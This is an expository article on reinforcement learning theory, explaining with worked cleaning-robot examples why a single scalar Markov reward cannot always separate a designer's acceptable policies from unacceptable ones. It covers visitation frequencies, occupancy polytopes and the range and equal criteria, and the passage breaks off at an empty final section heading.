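# Why a single scalar Markov reward cannot always separate acceptable from unacceptable policies

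## Policies, rewards and visitation frequencies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts step by step, learns to maximise its total reward. Rewards are numbers that the designer assigns to what happens. In the standard theory, a reward is scalar, meaning one number per step, and Markov, meaning that the number depends only on the current state of the world, the action and the next state. Maximising the expected discounted sum of such rewards is the field's most common way to specify an objective, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*.

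This practice rests on a general belief that the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out the conditions on preferences under which it holds. A narrower question can be answered with only arithmetic and some geometry. If a designer can sort the possible ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable ones, is there always a scalar Markov reward that scores the acceptable ones higher?

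### A robot with two states

A cleaning robot is either in its dock or in the room, and it starts in the dock. In the dock, it can leave, which always takes it to the room, or charge. At each step that it charges, someone in the household sends it into the room with probability 1/3; otherwise it stays in the dock. In the room, it can clean, which keeps it there, or return to the dock.

The environment consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the start state and a discount factor γ (gamma). The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Adding a reward function to the environment gives a Markov decision process.

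A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, so the robot has four: leave–clean, charge–clean, leave–return and charge–return, where the first word is the action in the dock and the second is the action in the room. Policies can also randomise or depend on the whole history, but Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that neither raises the best achievable value in a finite environment.

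The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step of cleaning and 0 for leaving or returning. Charging gives 0 if the robot stays in the dock and −3 if the household interrupts it. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the start state. Leave–clean receives 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so its value is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Charge–clean has value v. Its first step has an expected reward of −1, because the household interrupts charging with probability 1/3. After that step, the robot is still in the dock with probability 2/3, where the value is again v, or in the room with probability 1/3, where cleaning forever has value 10. So v = −1 + 0.9 × (2/3 × v + 1/3 × 10), which gives v = 5.

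### Value as a dot product

Another way to reach the same numbers is to count first and reward afterwards. For each state s and action a, the visitation frequency of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes a in s:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

Here t = 0, 1, 2, … is the step, and Pr is the probability under the policy. Visitation frequencies are also called occupancy measures or state-action frequencies. With γ = 0.9, a visit at step 0 counts in full and a visit at step 10 counts about a third. Equivalently, if the process ended with probability 0.1 after each step, ρ(s, a) would be the undiscounted expected number of times action a is taken in state s before the end. The frequencies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply the frequencies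 by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. This scaling does not affect anything below.

For the robot the frequencies and values are these, rounded to two decimals:

| Policy | leave | charge | clean | return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave–clean | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| charge–clean | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| leave–return | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| charge–return | 0 | 7.69 | 0 | 2.31 | −7.69 |

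The last column follows from the other four. Write R(s, a) for the average reward of taking a in s, with the average running over the possible next states; for charging this is −1. Then:

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

= Σₜ γᵗ · Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) · R(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · ρ(s, a)

The first line is the definition of value. The second splits the expectation into time steps, which is valid because discounting makes the infinite sum converge, and replaces each reward with its average over next states. The third groups the terms for each state and action across all time steps. The inner sum is then the visitation frequency. Grand-Clément gives the derivation for rewards that depend on the next state, as they do here, and it also holds for policies with memory.

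The result is the dot product of the reward vector, with entries R(s, a), and the frequency vector, with entries ρ(s, a), which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For charge–clean, this is −1 × 2.5 + 1 × 7.5 = 5, as before.

The designer controls only the reward vector. The policy and the environment fix the frequencies, and nothing else about the policy affects its value. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same value under every scalar Markov reward, however different they look to the designer. If two policies have different frequencies, some reward ranks the first above the second. One such reward vector is the first policy's frequencies minus the second's, because the difference between the policies' values is then a sum of squares, which is positive. Policies with different frequencies can therefore be impossible to separate only when one reward has to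 get several comparisons right at once.

### The shape of the possible frequencies

Not every list of four non-negative numbers describes something the robot could do. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere: from the start, or from an earlier visit to some state, discounted by one step. For the robot this gives one equation per state:

leave + charge = 1 + 0.9 × (2/3 × charge + return)

clean + return = 0.9 × (leave + 1/3 × charge + clean)

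These are the flow equations. Every policy's frequencies satisfy them, and every non-negative solution comes from some policy. Grand-Clément gives the recipe for finding it: in each state, take each action with probability equal to its share of that state's total frequency. Where the total is zero the policy never visits the state, and any choice there will do. (For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes slightly too far in calling the match between policies and frequencies a bijection.)

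The robot's four frequencies must satisfy two flow equations, which leaves two of them free, so all possible combinations can be plotted in two dimensions. The horizontal axis shows the frequency of charging and the vertical axis shows the frequency of returning. The flow equations then determine the frequencies of leaving and cleaning. The four deterministic policies, marked by their initials, are the corners of a quadrilateral, and all other policies lie on its edges or inside it.

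```
return
 4.7 LR
     |   .
     |           .
     |                   .
     |                          .
     |                                  .
 2.3 |                                     CR
     |                                  .
     |                            .
     |                       .
     |                 .
 0   LC----------CC
     0           2.5                       7.7   charge
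```

In larger environments the figure has more dimensions and is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, finitely many corners and no dents. It has flat faces because frequencies cannot be negative. It has no dents because the average of two solutions of the flow equations is also a solution.

A robot can average two policies by tossing a coin once, before it starts, and running leave–clean on heads and charge–clean on tails. The frequencies are then the midpoint of the bottom edge, and the value is 7, the midpoint of 9 and 5. If the robot instead tosses a fresh coin at every step it spends in the dock, its value is 7.86, because a robot that leaves and then cleans never returns to the dock, so it charges less often. To match the single coin toss, it has to charge with probability 5/7 at each step in the dock. Value is linear in the frequencies but not in the policy's probabilities,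 which is why the geometry uses the space of frequencies.

Because value is linear, it forms a tilted plane over the drawing. If we use the flow equations to eliminate leaving and cleaning, the value of any policy under the reward above is 9 − 1.6 × charge − 1.9 × return. Points of equal value lie on straight parallel lines, and value falls steadily as one moves right or up. A different reward can tilt the plane in a different direction but cannot bend it, so a weighted average of several points never scores higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the same picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, with the reward as an arrow across the polytope and its level lines at right angles to the arrow.

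Deterministic policies always supply the corners. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the frequencies of all policies form the convex hull of the deterministic ones, that is, the set of all their weighted averages. Given a randomising policy, they choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomising policy also uses. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's frequencies that leaves no entry negative. After rescaling, the remainder still satisfies the flow equations and uses at least one fewer action. They repeat this until the remainder is deterministic, which gives the original frequencies as a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies.

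*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that every deterministic policy lies at a corner of the polytope, not between other policies. A weighted average of visitation frequencies includes every action taken by any of the policies being averaged. If the average includes only one action in each state visited, those policies must all take that action there, so they all have the same frequencies as the average. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same match between corners and deterministic policies for long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

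### What Alice wants and what Bob maximises

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the designer's problem with two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises reward. Alice can tell Bob what she wants only through a reward function. The story separates the question of what a task is from the question of how to express it to Bob. Reward is one way to express a task, and we can judge how well it does so only after saying what tasks are.

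Abel and colleagues' simplest answer is a set of acceptable policies, which is any non-empty set of deterministic policies. Alice approves of the policies in the set and rejects the rest. This is more expressive than naming a single best policy. They also consider full or partial rankings of policies, and rankings of the paths an agent might take through the states.

A reward can express a set of acceptable policies in either of two senses. Under the equal criterion, all acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a strictly lower value, so the acceptable policies are all optimal. Under the range criterion, every acceptable policy must still have a strictly higher value than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies may differ in value. Abel and colleagues define the range criterion as near-optimality within some margin ε, but ε can be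 arbitrarily large, so only the strict separation constrains the reward. A reward that meets the equal criterion also meets the range criterion.

Suppose Alice wants the robot to clean whenever it is in the room and does not care what it does in the dock. Her acceptable set is leave–clean and charge–clean. The reward used so far meets the range criterion, since the acceptable policies' values, 9 and 5, both exceed the other two, 0 and −7.69, but it fails the equal criterion. Alice can fix this by giving 0.6 for every step of charging, interrupted or not. Both acceptable policies are then worth 9, while leave–return is worth 0 and charge–return is worth 4.62. On the drawing, the value is now 9 − 1.9 × return, and its level lines are parallel to the bottom edge, whose two ends are the acceptable policies.

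Abel and colleagues ask whether Alice can always do this, under six assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The policies that Alice sorts are deterministic.
- The reward is Markov and involves no randomness of its own.
- The discount factor is part of the environment, so Alice takes it as given.
- A policy's value from the start state decides whether the reward expresses the task.
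- The effect of the reward on how Bob learns plays no role.

Papers treat the discount factor differently. Subramani and colleagues count it as part of the objective, which gives Alice one more thing to adjust. Changing it moves the corners of the polytope. At γ = 0.5, for example, leave–clean has a frequency of 1 for leaving and only 1 for cleaning. If Bob may begin in any of several states, Alice can still use a single start state by adding an artificial one from which every action leads to those states with the right probabilities. A stricter test would require acceptable policies to beat unacceptable ones from every state, but Abel and colleagues set it aside for simplicity.

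They prove that for some combinations of environment and acceptable set, no suitable reward exists. Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate this in *The syntax and semantics of goals* as a claim about any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, Alice can express any acceptable set by assigning a reward of 1 to each approved action and 0 to the others.

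## Using each action in exactly one of two states

Suppose the cleaning robot now works every morning and every evening, and each time it can vacuum or mop. It starts in the morning, and morning and evening alternate whatever it does. Alice wants both jobs done every day, in either order. She approves of vacuuming in the morning and mopping in the evening, or the reverse. She rejects vacuuming both times or mopping both times.

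Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of the same example, with two states, two actions, and a task that requires the agent to choose each action in exactly one state. This pattern is exclusive or (XOR), the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. In the household version, the two statements are that the robot mops in the morning and that it mops in the evening.

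### Adding up the frequencies

The mornings are steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With γ = 0.9, their discounted number is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263. Each evening comes one step after a morning, so the discounted number of evenings is 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737. The robot cannot change either number and can only choose which action it takes in the mornings and which it takes in the evenings.

| Policy (morning–evening) | morning vacuum | morning mop | evening vacuum | evening mop | Alice |
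|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vacuum–mop | 5.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.737 | accepts |
| mop–vacuum | 0 | 5.263 | 4.737 | 0 | accepts |
| vacuum–vacuum | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | 0 | rejects |
| mop–mop | 0 | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 | rejects |

The two acceptable rows add up to (5.263, 5.263, 4.737, 4.737), and so do the two unacceptable rows. Value is the dot product of rewards and frequencies, so every scalar Markov reward gives

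V(vacuum–mop) + V(mop–vacuum) = V(vacuum–vacuum) + V(mop–mop)

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no reward can meet the range criterion or the stricter equal criterion. Random rewards would not help, because only their averages affect value.

If we plot how often each policy mops in the morning against how often it mops in the evening, the four policies form the corners of a rectangle. The acceptable ones, VM and MV, lie at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

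```
evening mop
 4.7  VM-------------MM
      |               |
      |               |
      |       x       |
      |               |
      |               |
 0    VV-------------MV
      0              5.3   morning mop
```

Vacuum–mop beats vacuum–vacuum only if mopping earns more than vacuuming in the evening, but mop–vacuum beats mop–mop only if vacuuming earns more. Alice wants the better evening job to depend on the morning's job, and a Markov reward for the evening cannot. A reward that could depend on the morning's job would remove this obstacle. The same conflict arises between the two comparisons of policies that differ only in the morning, so any Markov reward gets at most two of the four comparisons right.

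Alice can still make one of her two policies the only optimal one. If she gives a reward of 1 for vacuuming in the morning and for mopping in the evening, and 0 otherwise, then vacuum–mop is worth 10, vacuum–vacuum 5.263, mop–mop 4.737 and mop–vacuum 0. Mop–vacuum comes last, although Alice likes it just as much as vacuum–mop. This happens with every reward that makes vacuum–mop the only optimal policy, because such a reward must favour vacuuming in the morning and mopping in the evening, and mop–vacuum does neither.

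### Two coin tosses with the same frequencies

The centre of the rectangle, marked x, lies on both diagonals. The robot reaches this point if it tosses a coin once, before it starts, and then follows vacuum–mop on heads and mop–vacuum on tails. It also reaches this point if it uses the coin to choose between vacuum–vacuum and mop–mop. Both procedures have the same frequencies, so they have the same value under every scalar Markov reward.

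Alice would be able to tell the two coins apart, because with the first the robot mops and vacuums every day, while with the second it either never mops or never vacuums. The coins differ in how they pair the morning's action with the evening's, but the frequencies include only the total for each action in each state.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, relates such acceptable sets to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Applied twice to Alice's preferences, it gives:

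- Alice prefers vacuum–mop to vacuum–vacuum, so she should prefer a toss between vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum to a toss between vacuum–vacuum and mop–vacuum.
- She prefers mop–vacuum to mop–mop, so she should prefer a toss between vacuum–vacuum and mop–vacuum to a toss between vacuum–vacuum and mop–mop.

She should therefore strictly prefer the first of these tosses to the last. But they have the same frequencies, so someone who judges policies by their frequencies must be indifferent between them. Miura suggests that such sets can be thought of as violating the axiom. That is right if two policies with the same frequencies count as the same option. If the options are whole histories, Alice does not violate the axiom, because she can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot does both jobs each day and 0 to every other history, and then maximise expected utility. Her preferences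 are coherent even though no scalar Markov reward can express them.

### Any transitions and any discount factor

The rectangle depends on the fixed schedule. If actions influence where the agent goes next, policies differ in how often they visit each state, and the simple sums no longer match. The robot from the previous section, with its dock and its room, is an example. Suppose Alice approves of exactly one of charging and returning, so that her acceptable policies are charge–clean and leave–return. The unacceptable ones are leave–clean and charge–return. Their frequencies form an irregular quadrilateral, but its diagonals still cross, and at the crossing point:

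0.863 × (charge–clean) + 0.137 × (leave–return) = 0.719 × (leave–clean) + 0.281 × (charge–return)

The same equation holds for the values under any reward. With the reward from the previous section, the left side is 0.863 × 5 + 0.137 × 0 = 4.32 and the right side is 0.719 × 9 − 0.281 × 7.69 = 4.32. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would again be larger.

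The diagonals cross in every environment with two states and two actions in which each policy visits both states. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that the polytope of frequencies is then a convex quadrilateral, with an edge between any two policies that differ in only one state. The acceptable policies differ in both states, so they lie at opposite corners, and the diagonals of a convex quadrilateral always cross.

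The policy improvement theorem gives a proof that needs no geometry and no assumption about state visits. For any policy and any reward, if taking a different action once in some state and then returning to the policy does better than following the policy throughout, the agent can take that action there every time. This raises the value of that state and does not lower the value of any other, because each visit to the state brings the same gain again. If no state has such an action, the policy is already optimal from every state.

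Suppose some reward gave both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones. The names below come from the vacuuming and mopping robot example, but the transitions and discount factor can be anything.

1. If mop–vacuum were not optimal from every state, the robot could change its action in one state without lowering its value from the start. A change in the morning gives vacuum–vacuum, and a change in the evening gives mop–mop. Alice rejects both, so an unacceptable policy would score at least as high as an acceptable one. Mop–vacuum must therefore be optimal from every state. The same holds for vacuum–mop.
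2. Two policies that are both optimal from every state have the same value in each state, namely the highest possible. In the morning, vacuuming (as in vacuum–mop) and mopping (as in mop–vacuum) are then equally good first moves for a robot that acts optimally afterwards. The same is true in the evening. Every combination of these actions is therefore optimal, including vacuum–vacuum and mop–mop, which contradicts the assumption.

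The reward that made vacuum–mop worth 10 illustrates the first step. Under that reward, mop–vacuum is worth 0. Changing only its morning action raises the value to 5.263, and changing only its evening action raises it to 4.737. Alice rejects both of the resulting policies.

Abel and colleagues state this more general result as their Proposition 4.2. Alice cannot express some tasks even if she may choose either the transition probabilities or the discount factor along with the reward. They assert in their appendix that exclusive or is such a task but do not work out why. The argument above shows why. It also means that treating the discount factor as part of the objective, as Subramani and colleagues do, does not help Alice here.

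The appendix adds that similar examples probably exist for any larger number of states and actions, and they do. Suppose Alice approves of only two policies, which differ in at least two states. Changing either policy in one state always produces a policy she rejects, so by the first step both would have to be optimal from every state. By the second step, a policy that copies one of them in a single state where they differ and the other everywhere else would also be optimal, but she rejects it. So in every finite environment where at least two states offer a choice of action, some acceptable set has no reward. Abel and Ho's claim about all finite environments is correct once this condition is added.

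Abel and colleagues mention a grid-world task, "always move the same direction", that a Markov reward cannot express for the same reason. Alice approves of four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. Moving in a different direction in a single cell breaks the rule, so all four would have to be optimal from every cell. Then every direction would be optimal in every cell, so policies that change direction between cells would be optimal too.

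### Rankings of policies and of paths

Theorem 4.1, the main negative result of Abel and colleagues, covers three kinds of task: sets of acceptable policies, partial rankings of policies, and partial rankings of trajectories, which are the paths of states and actions an agent takes. Each kind includes a task, in some environment, that no scalar Markov reward can express. The exclusive-or example proves all three parts.

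The result also applies to rankings of policies. Under the equal criterion, an acceptable set is a ranking with two levels, so a reward that expressed this ranking would also express the set, and no such reward exists.

The restriction also limits how Alice can rank the four vacuuming and mopping policies. There are 24 possible orders without ties, but only eight can come from a reward. She can choose any of the four as the best, but the worst must then be the policy that differs from it in both states. The remaining two can go in either order. This agrees with an intuition that Abel and colleagues offer about their theorem, that tasks fail when they involve policies whose values have to be correlated. Mop–mop and mop–vacuum behave identically every morning, so one cannot be best and the other worst unless some policies tie.

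A ranking of trajectories compares what happens on single runs, without averaging over chance. Abel and colleagues include this kind of task because it can express how an agent should reach a goal as well as which goal it should reach, for instance safely and within thirty steps. A reward expresses such a ranking if the discounted sums of rewards along the paths come out in the right order. Let Alice rank the robot's possible first days, each consisting of two steps. She prefers the two days with both jobs to the two days with only one. Write R(morning, mop) for the reward for mopping in the morning, and so on. The discounted sums for the two good days are:

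- vacuum, then mop: R(morning, vacuum) + 0.9 × R(evening, mop)
- mop, then vacuum: R(morning, mop) + 0.9 × R(evening, vacuum)

Together, the totals for the two good days include each of the four rewards once, with the evening rewards discounted. The totals for the two bad days add up to the same amount, so the good days cannot both score higher than both bad days. This comparison covers a single day, so it does not depend on how often the robot returns to each state in the long run. Each day's total is a morning term plus an evening term, so it cannot reward the robot for how its two actions relate.

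### A set that passes one criterion and fails the other

Suppose Alice relaxes. She now only objects to mopping both times, because the floor would never be free of dust. Her acceptable policies are vacuum–vacuum, vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum. She gives a reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping, at any time of day:

| Policy | Value | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| vacuum–vacuum | 10 | accepts |
| vacuum–mop | 5.263 | accepts |
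| mop–vacuum | 4.737 | accepts |
| mop–mop | 0 | rejects |

Every acceptable policy has a higher value than the unacceptable one, so the reward meets the range criterion. No reward can meet the equal criterion here. If the three acceptable policies all had the same value c, the equation for the sums would be c + c = c + V(mop–mop), so the unacceptable policy, mop–mop, would also have value c. Abel and colleagues use this set to prove that a reward can express some tasks under the range criterion that no reward can express under the equal criterion.

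Alice is indifferent between her three policies, but the reward that meets the range criterion puts vacuum–vacuum 4.737 points ahead of vacuum–mop and 5.263 points ahead of mop–vacuum. To accept all three, she has to set the margin ε so wide that a policy counts as near-optimal even if it earns less than half as much as the best one. If Bob fully maximises this reward, he will always vacuum, which is acceptable, but he will have a reason to avoid mopping that Alice never had.

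### When the range criterion can succeed

As in the drawing, a scalar reward always divides the space of frequencies with a straight cut (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more), and all acceptable policies have to be on the higher side. Miura states the exact condition using two convex hulls, one of the acceptable policies' frequency vectors and one of the unacceptable policies'. A scalar reward can put every acceptable policy at or above some threshold and every unacceptable policy below it exactly when the two hulls have no point in common. For finitely many policies this is the range criterion, since the threshold can be the lowest value of any acceptable policy.

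Miura takes the result from a 1965 theorem by Olvi Mangasarian on separating patterns, but the reasons are elementary. If the hulls share a point, a reward that separated the policies would have to give that point a value at or above the threshold, because it is a weighted average of acceptable policies, and also below the threshold, because it is a weighted average of unacceptable ones, which is impossible. In the exclusive-or example, the hulls share the centre of the rectangle.

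If the hulls do not meet, their closest points define a reward that separates the policies. Let p in the acceptable hull and q in the unacceptable hull be these points, and use p − q as the reward vector. No acceptable policy then has a lower value than p. If one did, a small move from p towards it would stay in the hull and come closer to q. Likewise, no unacceptable policy has a higher value than q. The value of p exceeds that of q by the squared distance between them, so a threshold halfway between the two values separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

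For the set that excludes only mop–mop, the unacceptable hull is the single corner MM. The acceptable hull is the triangle formed by the other three corners. The point of the triangle closest to MM lies on the diagonal between VM and MV, and the recipe gives these rewards:

- morning: 2.36 for vacuuming, −2.36 for mopping
- evening: 2.62 for vacuuming, −2.62 for mopping

Vacuum–vacuum is then worth 24.8, vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum are both worth 0, and mop–mop is worth −24.8. The evening rewards are slightly larger because the discounted number of evenings is slightly smaller.

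Miura lets Alice leave some policies unclassified, whereas Abel and colleagues count every policy outside the acceptable set as unacceptable. Suppose that Alice accepts vacuum–mop and mop–vacuum, rejects mop–mop and has no opinion on vacuum–vacuum. The reward above then separates the policies she accepts from the one she rejects. However, it also makes vacuum–vacuum the best policy by a wide margin, so a robot that maximises it will follow the policy on which Alice has no opinion. If she requires both of her acceptable policies to be optimal, no reward can separate them from mop–mop, because the equation for the sums then makes all four policies equal in value.

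Miura's condition also detects failures that changing a policy's action in one state at a time does not reveal. The policy improvement argument implies that if a set passes the range criterion, such changes can turn any acceptable policy into any other without leaving the set. Abel and colleagues prove this while developing their linear program for finding rewards. Exclusive or lacks this property because every single change leads out of the set. But some sets have the property and still have no suitable reward.

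The robot now works three times a day, in the morning, afternoon and evening, again on a fixed schedule. Alice does not want it to vacuum a wet floor, so once it has mopped, it must keep mopping until the end of the day. The floor dries overnight. Four policies are acceptable: never mop, mop in the evening only, mop in the afternoon and evening, and mop all day. Each differs from the one before it in a single state, so the set is connected. Between them, never mopping and mopping all day use each action exactly once at each time of day. So do two unacceptable policies, mopping in the afternoon only and mopping in the morning and evening. The frequencies of each pair therefore have the same sum, and the midpoints of the two pairs coincide. The hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable sets meet there, so no scalar Markov reward expresses this sensible rule.

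### When the equal criterion can succeed

The equal criterion is stricter than a cut between two groups, because the acceptable policies must all lie on the highest level line that still touches the polytope, and no other policy may lie on it. The part of a polytope that such a line or plane touches is called a face. In the rectangle, a face can be a corner, a side or, when the reward makes all policies equal, the whole figure. For every face, some reward gives the highest value exactly on that face. An acceptable set therefore passes the equal criterion if and only if its policies are exactly the corners of one face.

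Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a version that a designer can check without drawing anything. Alice lists one or more permitted actions for each state. A policy is acceptable if, in every state, it uses only the actions listed for that state. Their proposition is that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward exactly when such lists can describe it.

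Given a list of permitted actions for each state, the reward can be 0 for every permitted action and −1 for every other. A policy that keeps to the lists has a value of 0, and a policy that departs from them in a state it visits has a negative value. Conversely, any reward determines such lists. The value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards does not depend on which optimal policy the agent follows, so the list for each state can be the actions with the highest such value. A policy is optimal if it always chooses from these lists.

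Alice's lists allow a free choice at each time, so if she permits two actions in the morning and two in the evening, she permits all four combinations. "Vacuum in the morning and do either job in the evening" passes, because the lists are vacuum for the morning and both jobs for the evening. Exclusive or fails, because its two policies together use both jobs at both times, so the lists would have to permit all four combinations. Excluding only mop–mop fails for the same reason.

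With two actions and a fixed schedule, one can count the sets that pass each criterion, including the set that contains every policy:

| Times of day | Possible acceptable sets | Pass the range criterion | Pass the equal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 255 | 103 | 27 |

With two times of day, the only sets that fail the range criterion are exclusive or and its opposite, "do the same job both times". Nine sets pass the equal criterion, one for each way to combine a list of allowed jobs for the morning (vacuum, mop or both) with a list for the evening. These sets also correspond to the faces of the rectangle, which are its four corners, its four sides and the whole rectangle. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* proves that faces and forbidden actions correspond in general. Forbidding some actions always leaves the policies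 of one face, and if every policy visits every state, different lists of allowed actions give different faces.

That last condition also matters for Skalse and Abate's proposition. They define an optimal policy by its value from the start, but their proof treats optimal policies as if they had to choose well in every state. A policy can be optimal from the start but choose badly in a state it never reaches. In the example of the robot with the dock and the room, suppose that nobody interrupts its charging any more, so a robot that charges stays in the dock forever. Alice gives 1 for charging, leaving and cleaning, and 0 for returning. Charge–clean and charge–return are both worth 10, because the robot never reaches the room. Leave–clean is also worth 10, but leave–return is worth only 5.26.

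Three policies are optimal from the starting state, but no lists of permitted actions describe exactly these three. The lists would have to permit charging and leaving in the dock, and cleaning and returning in the room, which would also permit leave–return. The proposition is correct if "optimal" means optimal from every state, or if every policy visits every state, as on the fixed schedule. The condition about faces holds without either restriction. Charge–clean and charge–return have the same frequencies, so they share a corner, and the three optimal policies lie at the two ends of one side of a triangle. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) deals with the same complication in processes that stop after a fixed number of steps, where policies that differ only in states they cannot reach also share one frequency vector.

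## Differences in unvisited states and across several environments

No single Markov reward can express the exclusive-or task, because it would have to get several comparisons right at once. In the second counterexample of Abel and colleagues, one comparison is enough to rule out every such reward. Alice approves of one policy, and one of the policies she rejects differs from it only in a state that neither reaches.

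In the version of the earlier dock-and-room example where nobody interrupts the robot's charging, Alice is setting the robot up for the night. She wants it to charge quietly and, if someone lifts it out and puts it down in the room, to go back to the dock without cleaning, so the only acceptable policy is charge–return.

### Identical histories

Starting from the dock, charge–return and charge–clean both charge at every step and never reach the room. Both have a frequency of 10 for charging and 0 for everything else, so no scalar Markov reward can rank one above the other.

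Rewards that depend on the past and combinations of several rewards cannot separate these two policies either. Both policies produce the same history: dock, charge, dock, charge, and so on forever. Any objective that scores a policy by what happens when the robot follows it must therefore give them the same score. In the exclusive-or example, the two coin tosses also had equal frequencies, but they produced different histories, so a reward that depends on the past could distinguish them.

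We can tell from a policy's frequencies which states it visits and, if it is deterministic, which action it takes in each of them. Two deterministic policies with equal frequencies can therefore differ only in states that neither visits.

Miura excludes such cases with a consistency condition. An acceptable set is consistent if no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. For every consistent set of deterministic policies, Miura proves that several rewards, each with a minimum value that a policy must reach, can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. For an inconsistent set, no number of rewards is enough.

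One could reply that Alice's preference is unreasonable because it concerns something that never happens. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) includes, among seven axioms for rational preferences, the requirement that if two policies generate identical processes from some initial state, the agent must be indifferent between following them from that state. Abel and colleagues note that this axiom explicitly excludes preferences like the one in their example.

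However, the axiom applies to pairs of a state and a policy. Alice has to be indifferent between charge–return and charge–clean from the dock, because they generate the same process there. She may prefer either from the room, where they generate different processes. Her preference is about what the robot does from the room, and it seems irrational only if we judge it from the dock.

She also has a practical reason for it. In her model of the house, a charging robot never reaches the room, but the model is wrong if a child picks the robot up and carries it there. If her reward does not cover the room, a robot that maximises it may do anything there.

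### Starting in every state

The usual fix is to give the robot at least a small probability of starting in each state. Suppose it starts in the room with probability 0.01 and in the dock otherwise, and Alice gives a reward of 1 for charging and 0 for everything else.

| Policy | leave | charge | clean | return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge–return | 0 | 9.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| charge–clean | 0 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 9.90 |
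| leave–return | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| leave–clean | 0.99 | 0 | 9.01 | 0 | 0 |

Charge–return is now the only optimal policy. Geometrically, the two charging policies no longer share a corner, so the triangle has become a quadrilateral with one very short side.

The advantage of charge–return is only 0.09 because it comes entirely from the rare starts in the room. Alice can widen it by making the rewards in the room larger in magnitude. A reward of −100 for each step of cleaning lowers charge–clean to −0.1 and leaves charge–return at 9.99. Disturbances during the run have the same effect as unusual starts. In the original example, where someone interrupts a third of the charging steps, a reward of 1 for charging gives 7.69 for charge–return and 2.5 for charge–clean.

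If every state has a positive starting probability, every policy visits every state and every acceptable set is consistent. Alice can then make any single deterministic policy the only optimal one by giving a reward of 0 for its actions and −1 for all others. The exact probabilities do not matter for the equal criterion, because a policy's overall value is a weighted average of its values from the starting states, so it is optimal overall only if it is optimal from each of them.

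Under the range criterion, the starting probabilities do matter, because the criterion also compares policies that are not optimal. With a reward of 1 for charging, 2 for returning and 0 otherwise, charge–clean has a higher value than leave–return (9.90 to 9.48) if the robot starts in the room 1% of the time, but a lower value (9 to 9.58) if it starts there 10% of the time. Pitis makes the same point with an environment that has two disconnected parts. If one policy is better in the first part and another is better in the second, the preference between them depends on where the agent is likely to be.

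Alice could instead apply the stricter test that acceptable policies must beat unacceptable ones from every state. The exclusive-or example fails this test too, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues note in the *Appendix* to their paper. Taken literally, the test does not repair the night-time example either, because charge–return and charge–clean still tie from the dock. Alice needs a weaker rule, under which the acceptable policy is at least as good from every state and strictly better from at least one. With the reward of 1 for charging, charge–return passes, because it ties with charge–clean at 10 from the dock and earns 9 rather than 0 from the room.

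### One task, two environments

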